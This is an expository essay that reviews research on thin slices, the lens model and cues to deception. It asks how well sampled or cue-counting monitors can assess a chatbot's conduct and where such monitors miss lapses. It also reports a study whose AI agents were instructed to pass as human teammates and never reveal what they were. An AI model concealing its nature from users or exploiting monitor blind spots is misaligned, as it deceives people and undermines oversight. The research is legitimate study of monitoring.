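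Three-minute slices also failed to represent 18-minute play sessions between mothers and their deaf children, in a study by James and colleagues that Murphy and Hall review. They wrote that coding only three minutes would have changed their conclusions considerably. Those slices were a sixth of each session, while the one-minute slices that worked for smiles and nods were only a fifteenth of the conversation. Taking a larger share of an interaction therefore doesn't guarantee a representative sample, so researchers have to check each behavior in each setting.

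### Strangers' impressions and real outcomes

Harvard psychologists Nalini Ambady and Robert Rosenthal introduced the term "thin slice" in *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (1992), a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling, of earlier studies. It covered 44 studies in which people saw, heard or read no more than five minutes of someone's behavior. Each study also had an outside criterion, such as whether the person was lying, whether a patient was depressed, or how a supervisor rated a therapist. Some studies shared participants, which left 38 independent results.

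All 38 correlations between the judgments and the criterion were positive, with a mean of 0.39. The judges had no special training. The mean was 0.31 for the 16 results on detecting lies, 0.41 for clinical outcomes and 0.47 for other social outcomes. A correlation of 0.39 gives about 70 correct calls in 100, by the same arithmetic that turned 0.3 into 65. The fair comparison is with the 50 percent that a coin toss would achieve. Ambady and Rosenthal instead compare it with being right about 30 percent of the time without the clips, but 30 percent is the judges' error rate.

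Longer clips did not produce better predictions. The seven results from clips of up to 30 seconds averaged 0.33 and the four from clips of four to five minutes averaged 0.45, but the groups in between showed no upward trend and the differences could have been due to chance. Murphy and Hall point out that this is a weak test of length, because the studies also differed in their participants and the outcomes predicted. Ten seconds might be enough for an easy judgment in one study, while five minutes might barely be enough for a hard one in another.

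The best-known thin-slice experiments used teachers. In *Half a Minute*, Ambady and Rosenthal (1993) used silent ten-second clips of 13 graduate students teaching undergraduates, taken from the beginning, middle and end of a class. Nine undergraduates who did not know the teachers rated every clip from 1 to 9 on 15 qualities, including warm, confident and competent. Each teacher's average rating across all the qualities had a correlation of 0.76 with the evaluations that the teacher's own students gave at the end of the semester. In a second study, eight raters watched clips of 13 high school teachers, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the principal's. Adjusting for the teachers' physical attractiveness barely changed either result.

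Other assistants counted specific acts in the same clips. The table shows how the overall impressions and some of the counts correlated with the teachers' evaluations.

| Measure from the clips | College teachers, rated by students | High school teachers, rated by principal |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers' overall impression | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Nods | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Smiles | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Frowns | −0.46 | −0.14 |
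| Touching the head | 0.12 | −0.49 |
| Fidgeting with the hands | −0.70 | not reported |

Raters' overall impressions predicted evaluations well in both groups, while most counts of specific behaviors did worse and some were inconsistent. Touching the head went with slightly better evaluations in one group and clearly worse ones in the other. Ambady and Rosenthal explain the weak results for smiles by their ambiguity, since a smile can be warm, condescending or threatening depending on what accompanies it. Raters could take that context into account, which a count of smiles leaves out.

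Hand fidgeting is the exception. A simple count of it predicted the students' evaluations almost as well as the overall impression did, which is evidence that a surface cue can be informative. But fidgeting was the strongest of 12 counted behaviors, and a researcher who tests 12 cues on 13 people has a good chance of finding one that looks strong by luck. The high school results do not include fidgeting, so they can't show whether the finding replicates.

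All of these figures are rough because there were only 13 teachers. By the standard formula, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.36 to 0.92 for the correlation of 0.76 and about −0.39 to 0.68 for the correlation of 0.20 for smiles, so the two ranges overlap substantially. The high school criterion was also coarse, because the principal gave every teacher a 4 or a 5 out of 5.

Ambady and Rosenthal then cut the clips to five and two seconds. For the college teachers, the correlation was 0.44 with five-second clips and 0.71 with two-second clips. For the high school teachers, it was 0.47 and 0.31. None of the differences between lengths was statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real one, and a real drop from 0.68 to 0.31 among high school teachers would matter a great deal. The basic finding has better support than the claim about length. In *Prediction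 of students' evaluations from brief instances of professors' nonverbal behavior*, Babad, Avni-Babad and Rosenthal filmed professors in 67 courses and found that nine-second clips without intelligible speech could predict students' end-of-course ratings.

### Surgeons' voices and malpractice claims

Ambady and colleagues (2002), in *Surgeons' tone of voice*, used audio recordings of routine office visits to test whether surgeons who had faced malpractice claims sounded different from those who hadn't. They took ten seconds from the first minute and ten from the last minute of each of two visits per surgeon, with different patients. This gave 40 seconds of speech per surgeon, a figure also reported in BMJ's *Dulcet tones of a surgeon's voice may have a hidden meaning* (2002). Raters who did not know the surgeons' claims history scored qualities including warmth, hostility, dominance and anxiety.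 They heard some clips with the words intact and others with only the tone of voice.

After controlling for the content of the speech, the team found that surgeons whose tone sounded more dominant were more likely to have faced claims (odds ratio 2.74, 95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 6.43). If half of the less dominant-sounding surgeons had faced claims, that ratio would mean that 73 percent of the more dominant-sounding ones had, with an interval from 54 to 87 percent. Surgeons who sounded more concerned or anxious were less likely to have faced claims (odds ratio 0.46). In the abstract, the team calls this result significant too, although its interval, 0.21 to 1.01, just includes 1, which would mean no difference.

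The claims came before the raters' judgments, so the study identified surgeons with past claims rather than predicting new ones. A lawsuit may also change how a surgeon talks to patients. The result is still striking because the raters had no medical records and heard less than a minute of each surgeon.

Relias Media's *The Tonal Qualities of Providers' Voice Predictive of History* describes a dominant tone as deep, loud, moderately fast, unaccented and clearly articulated. Software can measure several of those features, but the raters scored dominance, and the study did not show that an automated monitor, such as a loudness meter, would pick out the same surgeons. A surgeon may be speaking loudly because the patient is hard of hearing.

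### One minute, two minutes or five

A fairer test of length compares short and long samples of the same conversations. Roter, Hall and colleagues (2011) did this in *Slicing it thin*, using a coding manual to classify what speakers said in the medical students' interviews. According to Murphy and Hall, coding one-minute slices from the early, middle and late parts predicted independent judgments of rapport as accurately as coding the full 15 minutes. A single minute did about as well as three minutes combined.

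This result is more encouraging for a cue-based monitor than the teacher studies are, because coded acts predicted a holistic judgment of rapport. Rapport is narrower than appropriateness, though.

Raters' overall impressions of rapport in the same interviews predicted some variables much less well when they were based on the first minute instead of all three. First-minute impressions predicted other variables as well or almost as well, including the patients' satisfaction and coders' ratings of warmth and respect.

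In the widest comparison, Murphy, Hall and colleagues (2019) measured nodding, smiling, gesturing, gazing, self-touch and speaking time in five studies, and used them to predict 33 outcomes, such as dominance and whether a person made a good impression. One-minute slices predicted the outcomes somewhat less well than the full five-minute videos, while two-minute slices did nearly as well.

Those comparisons show how much predictive power a researcher loses by using less video, but not that the full video predicts well. In Murphy and Hall's invented example, five minutes of gaze correlates with likability at 0.30, two minutes at 0.29 and one minute at 0.26. A researcher could reasonably accept that small loss. But if five minutes of some cue correlated with appropriateness at only 0.05, a two-minute slice could match that correlation and still be almost useless for predicting appropriateness.

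Longer samples of behavior led to more accurate judgments in some studies but not in others. In one study that Murphy and Hall review, people who saw five seconds of video judged four of five major personality traits better than chance. The exception was agreeableness, roughly how kind and cooperative someone is, which is the trait closest to considerate conduct. In another study, people judged personality more accurately from clips of 25 to 30 minutes than from clips of five to ten minutes. In a study of criminal offenders, however, judgments of psychopathy were, on one measure, most accurate from the shortest clips.

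Nearly all of this work uses video or sound, whereas many chatbots communicate only in text. Murphy and Hall knew of only one study that examined length and accuracy in written material. Its researchers divided students' two-page personal narratives into fifths and had readers judge the writers' personalities from shorter and longer portions. Readers judged extraversion, agreeableness and openness to experience more accurately when they read more, but they judged neuroticism less accurately from the full narrative than from any shorter portion that started at the beginning. In the 1992 meta-analysis, judgments from transcripts had an average correlation of 0.29 with the criterion, compared with 0.54 for judgments from the face and body. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and only six results involved transcripts. Still, it would be unwise to expect a text monitor to match the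 correlation of 0.76 from silent video of teachers.

The narrow range of participants also limits the findings. Murphy and Hall knew of no study comparing slices in which the participants were not predominantly White, European or American. A pause or a steady gaze may be more or less representative of someone's behavior where people have other habits of conversation.

### Counting, timing and rating the same smile

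Researchers also have to choose whether to measure a behavior in a slice, such as smiling, by counting it, timing it, or rating how much of it occurred. In *How Long?*, Murphy, Ruben and colleagues (2025) tested whether these methods agree, using five existing sets of recordings of friends talking, students negotiating a job contract, strangers chatting by video, men in job interviews, and men presenting to a virtual audience. Coders measured gaze, gestures, nods and smiles in two- or three-minute slices, using at least two of the three methods. Ratings ran from 1 (little or none of the behavior) to 9 (a great deal).

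The methods mostly agreed well. All but one of the correlations fell between 0.51 and 0.85:

| Behavior | Methods compared | Correlation in each set of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Duration and rating | 0.81, 0.84 |
| Gestures | Count and rating | 0.72, 0.62 |
| Smiles | Count and duration | 0.75, 0.65, 0.81 |
| Smiles | Count and rating | 0.85 |
| Nods | Count and rating | 0.80, 0.51, 0.30 |

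The weak result, 0.30 for nods, came from the presentations. The presenters wore masks, and the experimenter had advised them to express themselves with gestures and movement. Careless coding is unlikely to explain the result, because the same coders had reliabilities of 0.97 for counts and 0.90 for ratings on the job interviews. Reliabilities that high would allow a correlation of up to √(0.97 × 0.90) = 0.93. Perhaps the presenters nodded too little to show clear differences, or the raters counted emphatic head movements that didn't fit the coding manual's description of a nod. The study did not test either explanation.

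Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same thing, in this case the amount of a behavior. A correlation of 0.85 means that people who smile often by count also tend to strike raters as smiling a lot, but it doesn't show what the smiles meant. Suppose one nurse smiles six times while telling a patient that a biopsy was clear, and another smiles six times while telling a patient that the cancer has spread. A count, a stopwatch and a rating of "how much did the nurse smile?" could all agree that the two nurses smiled equally, although the second patient would probably find the smiling cruel.

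Murphy and colleagues write that their study cannot show whether counts and ratings of smiling predict friendliness equally well. They also did not test holistic qualities such as friendliness or self-assurance. A company can therefore cite the study to support replacing one measure of smiling with another, but not to support using smiles as a measure of good conduct.

### From impressions to counted cues

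The thin-slice results show that groups of people can form useful impressions from very little behavior. Using these results to justify a cue counter also requires assuming that the counted cues carry the information people used. The teacher studies give reason to doubt this. Among the high school teachers, counted smiles correlated 0.71 with the strangers' overall impressions but only 0.33 with the principal's rating. A cue can correlate much more strongly with observers' impressions than with the outcome, and psychologists analyze this difference with a framework called the lens model.

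The teacher results also depended on averaging several people's impressions. For the college teachers, the average of nine raters had a reliability of 0.85, compared with 0.36 for a typical single rater. The standard correction implies that one rater's impressions would have correlated with the students' evaluations at only about 0.76 × √(0.36/0.85) = 0.49. Ambady and Rosenthal advise averaging judgments and taking them from the situation in which the outcome matters, as they did when they used impressions of teachers teaching to predict teaching evaluations.

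Most thin-slice studies compare people. Half a minute of teaching can predict a semester's evaluations because some teachers are consistently more engaging than others. A monitor that flags conversations instead has to find differences between conversations that may all come from the same chatbot. The closest equivalent of the teacher studies would be to use short excerpts from 13 chatbots to predict how users rate each one over several months. Accurate predictions would help a company choose a chatbot, but they wouldn't show that the same excerpts could identify that chatbot's bad conversations.

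Still, the findings on fidgeting, the coded acts in the medical interviews and the comparison across 33 outcomes all suggest that counted cues can carry useful information. Murphy and Hall also describe a study in which vocal cues such as pauses and intonation, taken from short parts of job interviews, predicted observers' judgments of how hireable the applicants were. Whether a particular cue predicts a particular judgment has to be tested directly and cannot be inferred from a result about strangers' impressions of teachers.

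An automated monitor does not have to rely on counts, either. In 2021, Murphy and Hall wrote that automated methods might be unable to code holistic qualities such as friendliness. Large language models can now rate such qualities, as they did in Kumar and colleagues' study of empathy. Rating an excerpt as a whole is closer to what the raters did in the teacher studies than counting words is, but the model's accuracy also needs separate evidence.

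### A lapse outside the slice

Even a perfect judge can't assess conduct that happened outside the excerpt. Correlations between behavior in an excerpt and in the whole interaction don't reveal this problem, because they mostly reflect ordinary behavior, such as who smiles more in general, and a single grave lapse may have little effect on them.

Suppose a chatbot behaves well for 29 minutes of a 30-minute voice call and insults the caller during the other minute. A reviewer divides the call into 30 one-minute slices and listens to three of them, chosen at random. The reviewer has a 10 percent chance of hearing the insult, and would need to listen to 29 of the 30 slices to have a 95 percent chance. If the chatbot insulted the caller in five separate minutes, three slices would include at least one of them about 43 percent of the time.

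Some lapses can't be recognized from any single minute. A widow might tell the bank's chatbot in minute 2 that her husband has died, and in minute 25 the chatbot might suggest that she talk the decision over with him. Someone who heard only minute 25 would find the suggestion considerate. A reviewer needs both minutes to recognize the mistake, and three random slices include both in only 28 of 4,060 combinations, or 0.7 percent. Slices from the middle of the call represent ordinary behavior best, but a reviewer who heard only those would always miss this mistake.

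Random slices can still help a company estimate how common lapses are. If 20 of 1,000 half-hour calls contain a one-minute insult, listening to three random minutes of every call should turn up about two of the insults. The company could multiply by ten to get a rough estimate of the total. Listening to 100 randomly chosen calls in full would take the same 3,000 minutes and also turn up about two insults on average, but it would give the reviewer enough context to recognize lapses like the one with the widow.

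Software can avoid the sampling problem by processing every minute of a call. But if it was tested against ratings from people who heard only excerpts, those ratings may omit lapses the software is supposed to find. If it correctly flagged an insult outside the excerpts, it would seem to have raised a false alarm.

A program that processes the whole conversation must also combine what it finds. In *An analysis of observation length requirements for machine understanding of human behaviors*, Nallan Chakravarthula, Baucom and colleagues (2019) studied this with transcripts of couples in therapy, which experts had rated for 27 kinds of behavior. Their programs moved through each transcript in windows of 3 to 100 words, scored every window, and combined the scores, so they covered the entire conversation rather than a thin slice of it.

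The programs' scores correlated with the experts' ratings at about 0.5 on average for negative behaviors, such as blame, and 0.4 for positive ones, such as affection. Short windows usually worked well for these emotional behaviors, and the median window gave the best summary. Problem-solving behaviors, such as negotiating, often needed longer windows. For these and for signs of unhappiness, such as withdrawal, the highest or lowest window often gave a better summary than the median, which suggests that informative moments were rare.

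The choice of summary matters even more for a grave lapse. If a monitor scores each minute of the call from 1 to 7, giving 6 to the 29 good minutes and 1 to the insult, the median is 6 and the mean is 5.8, so both make the call look fine. The minimum, 1, reveals the insult, but it is sensitive to the monitor's mistakes. If the monitor wrongly scores one harmless minute in 100 as a 1, and these errors are independent, about 26 percent of harmless half-hour calls will contain at least one error. Among the 1,000 calls, the company would have to review about 275 to find the 20 with an insult.

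## Separating cues that predict from cues that people use

Among the high school teachers, smiles were much more closely related to strangers' impressions than to the principal's rating. The lens model treats these two relations as separate properties of a cue. It describes how people judge something they cannot observe directly, such as tomorrow's weather or a job applicant's ability, from cues they can observe. According to *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025), the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the model to study vision, using an analogy from his colleague Fritz Heider. Someone looking at a distant tree infers its distance from cues such as how clear the tree looks.

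Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical judgment in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The IQ score was the criterion, the four features were the cues, and each psychologist was a judge.

Cue validity is how strongly a cue relates to the criterion, here how strongly an inkblot feature relates to the IQ score. Cue use is how strongly the cue relates to the judge's verdict, here a psychologist's estimate of the IQ score. The judge's accuracy, which researchers call achievement, is the correlation between verdict and criterion. The median for Hammond's ten psychologists was 0.47.

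A judge can overlook a cue with high validity or rely on one with almost none. For the high school teachers, smiles had a cue use of 0.71 and a cue validity of 0.33, with the principal's rating as the criterion. A designer who chose cues by their effect on observers would therefore expect counting smiles to predict that rating much better than it does.

Cues also tend to occur together, which makes their separate correlations hard to interpret. If a chatbot's longer replies contain more apologies and users like long replies, apologies will correlate with approval even if nobody cares about them. Researchers address this by fitting one statistical model to all the cues, which estimates what each cue adds when the others stay the same.

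### The lens model equation

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of Linear Judgment*, set out an equation that divides a judge's accuracy into parts. It requires two linear formulas, each of which multiplies every cue by a weight and adds up the results. One formula predicts the criterion and the other predicts the judge's verdicts from the same cues. The judge's accuracy, r, is then

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

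Re is the correlation between the criterion and the predictions of the formula that best predicts it, so it measures how well the cues predict the criterion. Rs is the same correlation for the judge's verdicts. It is low if the judge weighs the cues differently from one case to the next, or uses information that the researcher did not count. G, the matching index, is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and it is high when the judge weighs the cues in roughly the way that best predicts the criterion. C is the correlation between what the first formula leaves unexplained in the criterion and what the second leaves unexplained in the verdicts.

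Suppose a bereavement counselor reads the bank chatbot's transcripts and estimates how grieving customers rated each one. A researcher counts the polite phrases, apologies and words in every transcript, and finds that Re = 0.5, Rs = 0.6, G = 0.8 and C = 0. The counselor's accuracy is

r = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

If the counselor and the customers both react to something the researcher did not count, such as whether the chatbot acknowledged the death, the unexplained parts of their judgments will rise and fall together. If C = 0.3, the second term is 0.3 × √0.75 × √0.64, or about 0.21, and the counselor's accuracy rises to about 0.45.

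A monitor might instead apply the counselor's own formula to every transcript. It would weigh the cues the same way each time, so Rs = 1. The cues would fully explain its scores, so the second term would be zero and its accuracy would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The monitor is more accurate than the counselor who reacts only to the counted cues, because it is more consistent, but less accurate than the one who also notices whether the chatbot acknowledged the death. With these values of G, Re and Rs, the counselor is more accurate than her own formula whenever C is above about 0.23.

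Better weights could raise the monitor's accuracy to 0.5, the value of Re, but no linear formula using only those three counts could do better on those transcripts. To exceed 0.5, the designer would need other cues or a nonlinear formula, such as one in which apologies raise the score only up to a point.

Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers. Average accuracy was 0.55, and replacing the judges with formulas fitted to their own judgments would have raised it to 0.64. Kaufmann and Athanasou (2009), in *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, found a lower average of 0.42 across 43 tasks, and 0.22 for the psychology tasks. These averages support the general case for formulas, but they are of little use for judging conduct. Karelaia and Hogarth excluded studies that compared one person's judgments with other people's,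 which is how appropriateness is usually assessed.

Their results also suggest that human judges may have more of an advantage in conversations than in the typical task. C averaged only 0.03 when researchers gave judges a set of cues, but 0.13 when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, as someone reading a transcript must. Karelaia and Hogarth take the higher figure as a sign that judges were using information missing from the researchers' formulas.

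The equation's results therefore depend on which cues a researcher measures. Murphy and Hall point out that researchers can find that judgments are accurate without identifying any cue that explains the accuracy, presumably because the judges used cues that nobody coded. A low Re for a set of word counts shows that those counts are poor predictors, but the transcript may still contain the information.

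### Lies leave weak traces

Research on lying tests the lens model on a large scale, using a criterion that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In a typical experiment, researchers ask some participants to lie and others to tell the truth, then show recordings of them to judges who don't know which is which. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 24,483 judges and found that the judges were right 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. They correctly classified 61 percent of the truths but only 47 percent of the lies.

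Judges may do this poorly because they look for the wrong signs or because liars give few signs. *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) provided evidence on the second explanation by combining 1,338 estimates for 158 cues. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming and more tense than people telling the truth, and their stories were less compelling. But many behaviors had little or no discernible relation to lying.

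*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compared those results with the cues that led judges to call someone a liar. These are some of the correlations. A negative correlation means that people who showed more of the cue were less likely to be judged liars, or less likely to be lying.

| Cue | Correlation with being judged a liar | Correlation with lying |
|---|---|---|
| Number of details | −0.37 | −0.20 |
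| Cooperative manner | −0.41 | −0.32 |
| Pleasant face | −0.44 | −0.05 |
| Silent pauses | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Eye contact | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Smiling | −0.02 | 0.00 |

Across the 57 cues with both kinds of data, the average strength of correlation was 0.25 with judgments of lying and 0.09 with actual lying. Part of that gap may arise because many studies averaged the verdicts of dozens of judges. Judges still tended to rely more on the more valid cues, since the two sets of correlations were themselves correlated at 0.59.

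To find out which explanation mattered more, Hartwig and Bond used the lens model equation. Combinations of cues predicted lying at 0.36 (Re) and judgments of lying at 0.63 (Rs), while typical accuracy was 0.21. Assuming that C = 0, they solved for the matching index:

G = 0.21 / (0.36 × 0.63) = 0.93

On this estimate, judges weighed the cues nearly as well as they could have. Their accuracy was low mainly because the cues carried little information, and partly because their verdicts did not follow the cues consistently.

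That value of G is less certain than it looks, because Hartwig and Bond inferred it from averages across different sets of studies. They note that a C of 0.02 to 0.06, the range an earlier review found for other kinds of judgment, would put G between 0.73 and 0.86. Using the medians for Re and Rs (0.46 and 0.61) instead of the weighted averages would give a G of 0.75. Even these lower values indicate fairly good matching, so weak cues still seem to be the larger problem.

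People were much worse at explaining which cues they used. In a survey of 58 countries that Hartwig and Bond cite, avoiding eye contact was the most commonly reported sign of lying in 51. Yet eye contact was more weakly related to judges' verdicts than most other cues were. The customers Burger King consulted may also have been wrong about which phrases affect how friendly they find an employee.

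Most of the cues with the strongest relation to verdicts also took interpretation to assess, so they were not surface cues. Judges tended to disbelieve people who seemed incompetent or ambivalent and stories that seemed implausible. Smiles and nods, which are easy to count, had almost no relation to either the verdicts or the truth.

Even the modest published figures for cue validity may be too high. Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, used simulations to show that small studies and the selective publication of positive results could have greatly inflated many of them. Combining cues does not necessarily help. UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* reports that psychologist Leanne ten Brinke's team predicted truthfulness with 90 percent accuracy from facial expressions, word counts and tentative phrases such as "I guess", but the findings did not carry over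 when the team tried to use them to spot deceptive appeals in new cases.

### When the criterion is also a verdict

Deception researchers can tell that a pleasant face is a poor guide to honesty because they know who lied. If they had lost those records and used a panel's opinion of who was lying as the criterion instead, the apparent validity of a pleasant face would have gone from −0.05 to about −0.44. A monitor that rated people with pleasant faces as honest would then have looked fairly accurate, although it had mostly learned the panel's prejudice.

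No such records exist for appropriateness. The criterion is the judgment of users, experts or some other group, so a cue can predict it in two ways. The cue may accompany the conduct that the judges are supposed to assess, or it may influence the judges even though it is unrelated to that conduct. A correlation between the cue and the judgment doesn't show which of these is happening.

Adding a second group of judges does not always expose the problem. Suppose customers and counselors both prefer long replies, regardless of content. This shared preference can raise Re, Rs and G if the researcher counts words, or C if the researcher doesn't. Either way, the two groups agree more closely, and their agreement counts as accuracy in the equation.

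Not every such influence is a bias, however. Thanking a customer is itself courteous, not just evidence of courtesy in the way an inkblot response might be evidence of intelligence. If judges rate a chatbot higher because it thanked someone for a favor, they may be assessing its conduct correctly.

One way to make this distinction is to ask whether judges would defend the cue's influence if someone pointed it out. Few people would defend trusting someone because of a baby face, although Hartwig and Bond found that baby-faced people were less likely to be judged liars (a correlation of −0.37). Many would defend marking a reply down because it thanked a widow for the news of her husband's death. Other cases are harder to classify. A user who likes a chatbot's cheerful tone might consider it part of good service, while a critic might consider it a distraction from a useless answer.

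Rapport, the sense of being in tune with someone, raises a similar problem, but it is more obvious who can judge it. In *Dyad Rapport and the Accuracy of Its Judgment Across Situations*, Bernieri and colleagues (1996) applied the lens model to pairs of men and women in an adversarial and a cooperative setting. They examined which observable cues indicated rapport and whether observers' judgments varied with those cues.

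If observers respond to cues other than those that indicate rapport, they are the wrong people to label a monitor's training data. *Is Love Blind?* (Aloni and Bernieri, 2004) cites earlier research which found that rapport in couples shows in positive emotion, mutual attention, closeness and the timing of the partners' movements. A monitor trained on observers' ratings would learn whichever cues the observers relied on. It could then reproduce their judgments well and still measure the pair's feelings poorly.

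Using two settings was also important. Two people who keep interrupting each other in a debate may be enjoying the argument, but the same interruptions could signal friction when they are planning something together. A formula fitted to one setting might give interruptions the wrong weight, or even the wrong sign, in the other.

It makes sense to prefer participants' reports of rapport, since rapport exists between them. The experiments on flattery showed that users' reports of appropriateness have no such clear priority.

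### Telling an AI teammate from a human one

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with AI systems in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*. They asked whether people could tell which of their teammates were AI, and whether they could have done so using surface cues. The 786 participants worked in groups of three, and each made two judgments, for a total of 1,572.

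Each group discussed one task by text for ten minutes. Some groups ranked items for surviving in winter, some debated a moral dilemma about self-driving cars, and others came up with a movie plot. Each group had zero, one or two AI agents, all with ordinary names such as Kevin. The researchers told participants they would work with other participants, but did not mention that some teammates might be AI. They instructed the agents to write casually, make occasional mistakes and never reveal what they were. Some agents were supportive, and others were contrarian.

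Afterward, participants rated each teammate's humanness, trustworthiness, supportiveness and tendency to create conflict. They also labeled each teammate human, AI or "not sure", and briefly explained why.

| Teammate | Judged AI | Judged human | Not sure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 217 | 358 | 110 | 685 |
| Human | 245 | 495 | 147 | 887 |

Participants labeled 32 percent of the AI teammates and 28 percent of the human teammates as AI. Yan and colleagues measured how well participants distinguished the two using d′, which is zero when people cannot tell two things apart. It was 0.117, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.257. Even at the top of that range, someone with no bias toward either answer would be right only about 55 percent of the time. When "not sure" responses are excluded, participants were right 54 percent of the time, and they would have been right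 56 percent of the time if they had called everyone human. Participants who knew more about AI did not do reliably better.

The transcripts contained far more information than these judgments suggest. Yan and colleagues measured how quickly each teammate replied, how varied their vocabulary was, and how often they used certain kinds of words. In groups with two humans and one AI, a formula based on these cues gave a randomly chosen AI teammate a higher score than a randomly chosen human about 98 percent of the time (an AUC, or area under the curve, of 0.983, where 0.5 is chance). When it had to pick the AI from each group, it succeeded in 95 percent of 149 groups. The researchers tested the formula on groups that they had not used to fit it, and removing the timing cues made almost no difference.

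The same cues hardly predicted what participants believed. A formula predicting whether they would call a teammate AI or human had an AUC of only 0.527. In the lens model, this means Re was high and Rs was low, whereas in the deception studies Re was the lower of the two. A low Rs limits the first term of the equation however informative the cues are. For example, if Re were 0.9 and Rs were 0.15, the first term could not exceed 0.135 even with perfect matching.

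Participants' judgments leaned in the wrong direction on one cue, conversational language. AI teammates used more of it, but participants were less likely to suspect a teammate who used more of it. With the other cues held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in the conversational language score multiplied the odds that the teammate was an AI by about 11, but multiplied the odds that participants would call the teammate an AI by about 0.8. The instruction to write casually may have led the agents to overdo a style that people associate with humans.

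Reply speed could mislead participants too. They were somewhat more likely to suspect teammates who answered quickly, and words such as "fast" and "quick" were typical of their explanations for wrong guesses or suspicions of AI. But speed was not a reliable sign of AI in the groups with two humans and one AI, and across all the groups, slower replies were associated with being an AI. The agents' speed was also a design choice. A scheduler checked the chat about every 25 seconds and let an agent write only half the time, so a different setting could have reversed this pattern.

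Yan and colleagues conclude that participants relied on familiar signs of AI that had little to do with who was actually AI. Participants used conversational language in the wrong direction, which supports this conclusion, but the low Rs could have other explanations. Participants may have responded to what their teammates said, which word categories and timing capture poorly. They may also have used the measured cues in opposite ways. If one person suspects fast typists and another suspects slow ones, each could be perfectly consistent, yet a formula fitted to both would give speed no weight. Testing this would require a separate formula for each person, and two judgments per person are far too few for that, compared with the 78 that each of Hammond's psychologists made.

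The ratings also show that participants noticed how their teammates behaved. On seven-point scales, they rated supportive agents at 5.77 for supportiveness and contrarian agents at 4.47. They also trusted the supportive agents more, by 5.57 to 4.87. They rated AI teammates slightly lower for humanness than human teammates, with averages of 5.10 and 5.40. Asking participants only to label each teammate as human or AI would have hidden most of that difference, which is a reason to collect graded ratings when testing a monitor.

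### What carries over to appropriateness

Whether Kevin is an AI is a matter of fact, and the researchers knew the answer for every teammate, so they could tell when participants were wrong. But if most participants had called one of Kevin's remarks appropriate and a formula had scored it as inappropriate, nobody could have looked up which was right.

The formula's near-perfect accuracy is therefore no reason to expect that surface cues will identify inappropriate conduct equally well. An AI agent can leave traces of its style in everything it writes, tactful or not, but inappropriate messages need not share a style, since one might be too cheerful for a funeral and another too solemn for a birthday. The formula may not even be as accurate for other AI agents. Yan and colleagues tested it on new groups, but with agents built to the same design, and agents given different instructions could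 produce different word counts.

Their method transfers better than their numbers. A researcher studying appropriateness can fit one formula to users' verdicts and another to an expert panel's, using the same cues, and compare the weights. If apologies raise users' ratings but not the experts', the results of a monitor that counts apologies will match the users' ratings better. The designer can use the comparison to identify which disagreement to investigate, though it can't show that the users are mistaken.

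The study also shows how much a monitor depends on its labels. If a company had trained an AI detector on the participants' guesses instead of the true identities, the detector would have learned almost nothing about who was an AI, even with the same transcripts and cues. It might also have learned to treat conversational language as a sign of being human. A company that trains an appropriateness monitor on hurried ratings runs a similar risk, but has no record of the right answers to reveal the mistake.

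Participants trusted the supportive agents more, but those agents were not necessarily better teammates. A contrarian who points out that the group has ranked a useless item first may be doing what a good teammate should. A monitor trained on the trust ratings could give that contribution a low score, and the error would be hard to notice because the people who supplied the ratings would tend to agree with the low score.

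## Counting acts in counseling, medicine and marriage research

Researchers who distrust quick ratings can use behavioral coding, in which trained people follow a written manual to classify each thing a speaker does. Psychologists have used this method for decades on counseling sessions, medical visits and couples' arguments. Coders sometimes have to interpret what they hear, for example to tell a question from disguised advice. Their work can show how well careful human counts predict judgments and outcomes.

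### How researchers build a coding system

Researchers begin by choosing a unit of analysis, the stretch of behavior that receives one code. This unit may be a speaking turn, a fixed interval such as 30 seconds, or an utterance, which is roughly one complete thought. "That sounds exhausting. What helped last time?" is one turn but two utterances, so a coder who gives each turn a single code has to ignore either the sympathy or the question.

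The manual defines each code, gives examples and settles borderline cases, such as whether "You've tried to quit before?" counts as a question. Coders need a lot of practice to apply a long manual consistently. Murphy and Hall mention a team that trained its coders for six months to use a family-interaction system with more than 40 codes, including "caring" and "irritated".

Next, two coders independently code some of the same sessions, and the researchers check how well they agree. Matching totals are not enough, because coders can reach the same total by marking different utterances. If each coder marks 10 of a session's 100 utterances as reflections but they never choose the same ones, they agree on only 80 utterances, fewer than the 82 expected by chance, and kappa is about −0.11. A counselor would then get different feedback on particular remarks depending on the coder.

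Coders can also give the whole session a global rating, such as an empathy score from 1 to 5. A global rating can reflect tone and timing, but it is harder to trace to specific things the counselor did. Murphy and Hall warn that asking someone to code or rate several things at once may inflate the correlations among them. If the same person counts a counselor's reflections and then rates the counselor's empathy, the count may influence the rating, so a fair comparison of the two methods needs separate coders.

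### Coding a counseling session

Motivational interviewing is a style of counseling for people who are unsure about making a change, such as drinking less. The counselor tries to draw out the client's own reasons for changing instead of arguing for the change. The method is unusually well suited to counting conversational acts because the counselor has a defined role, trains in particular conversational skills, and can be assessed with an agreed manual. Murphy and Hall cite a study whose coders trained for more than 40 hours over four weeks on one such manual, the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code.

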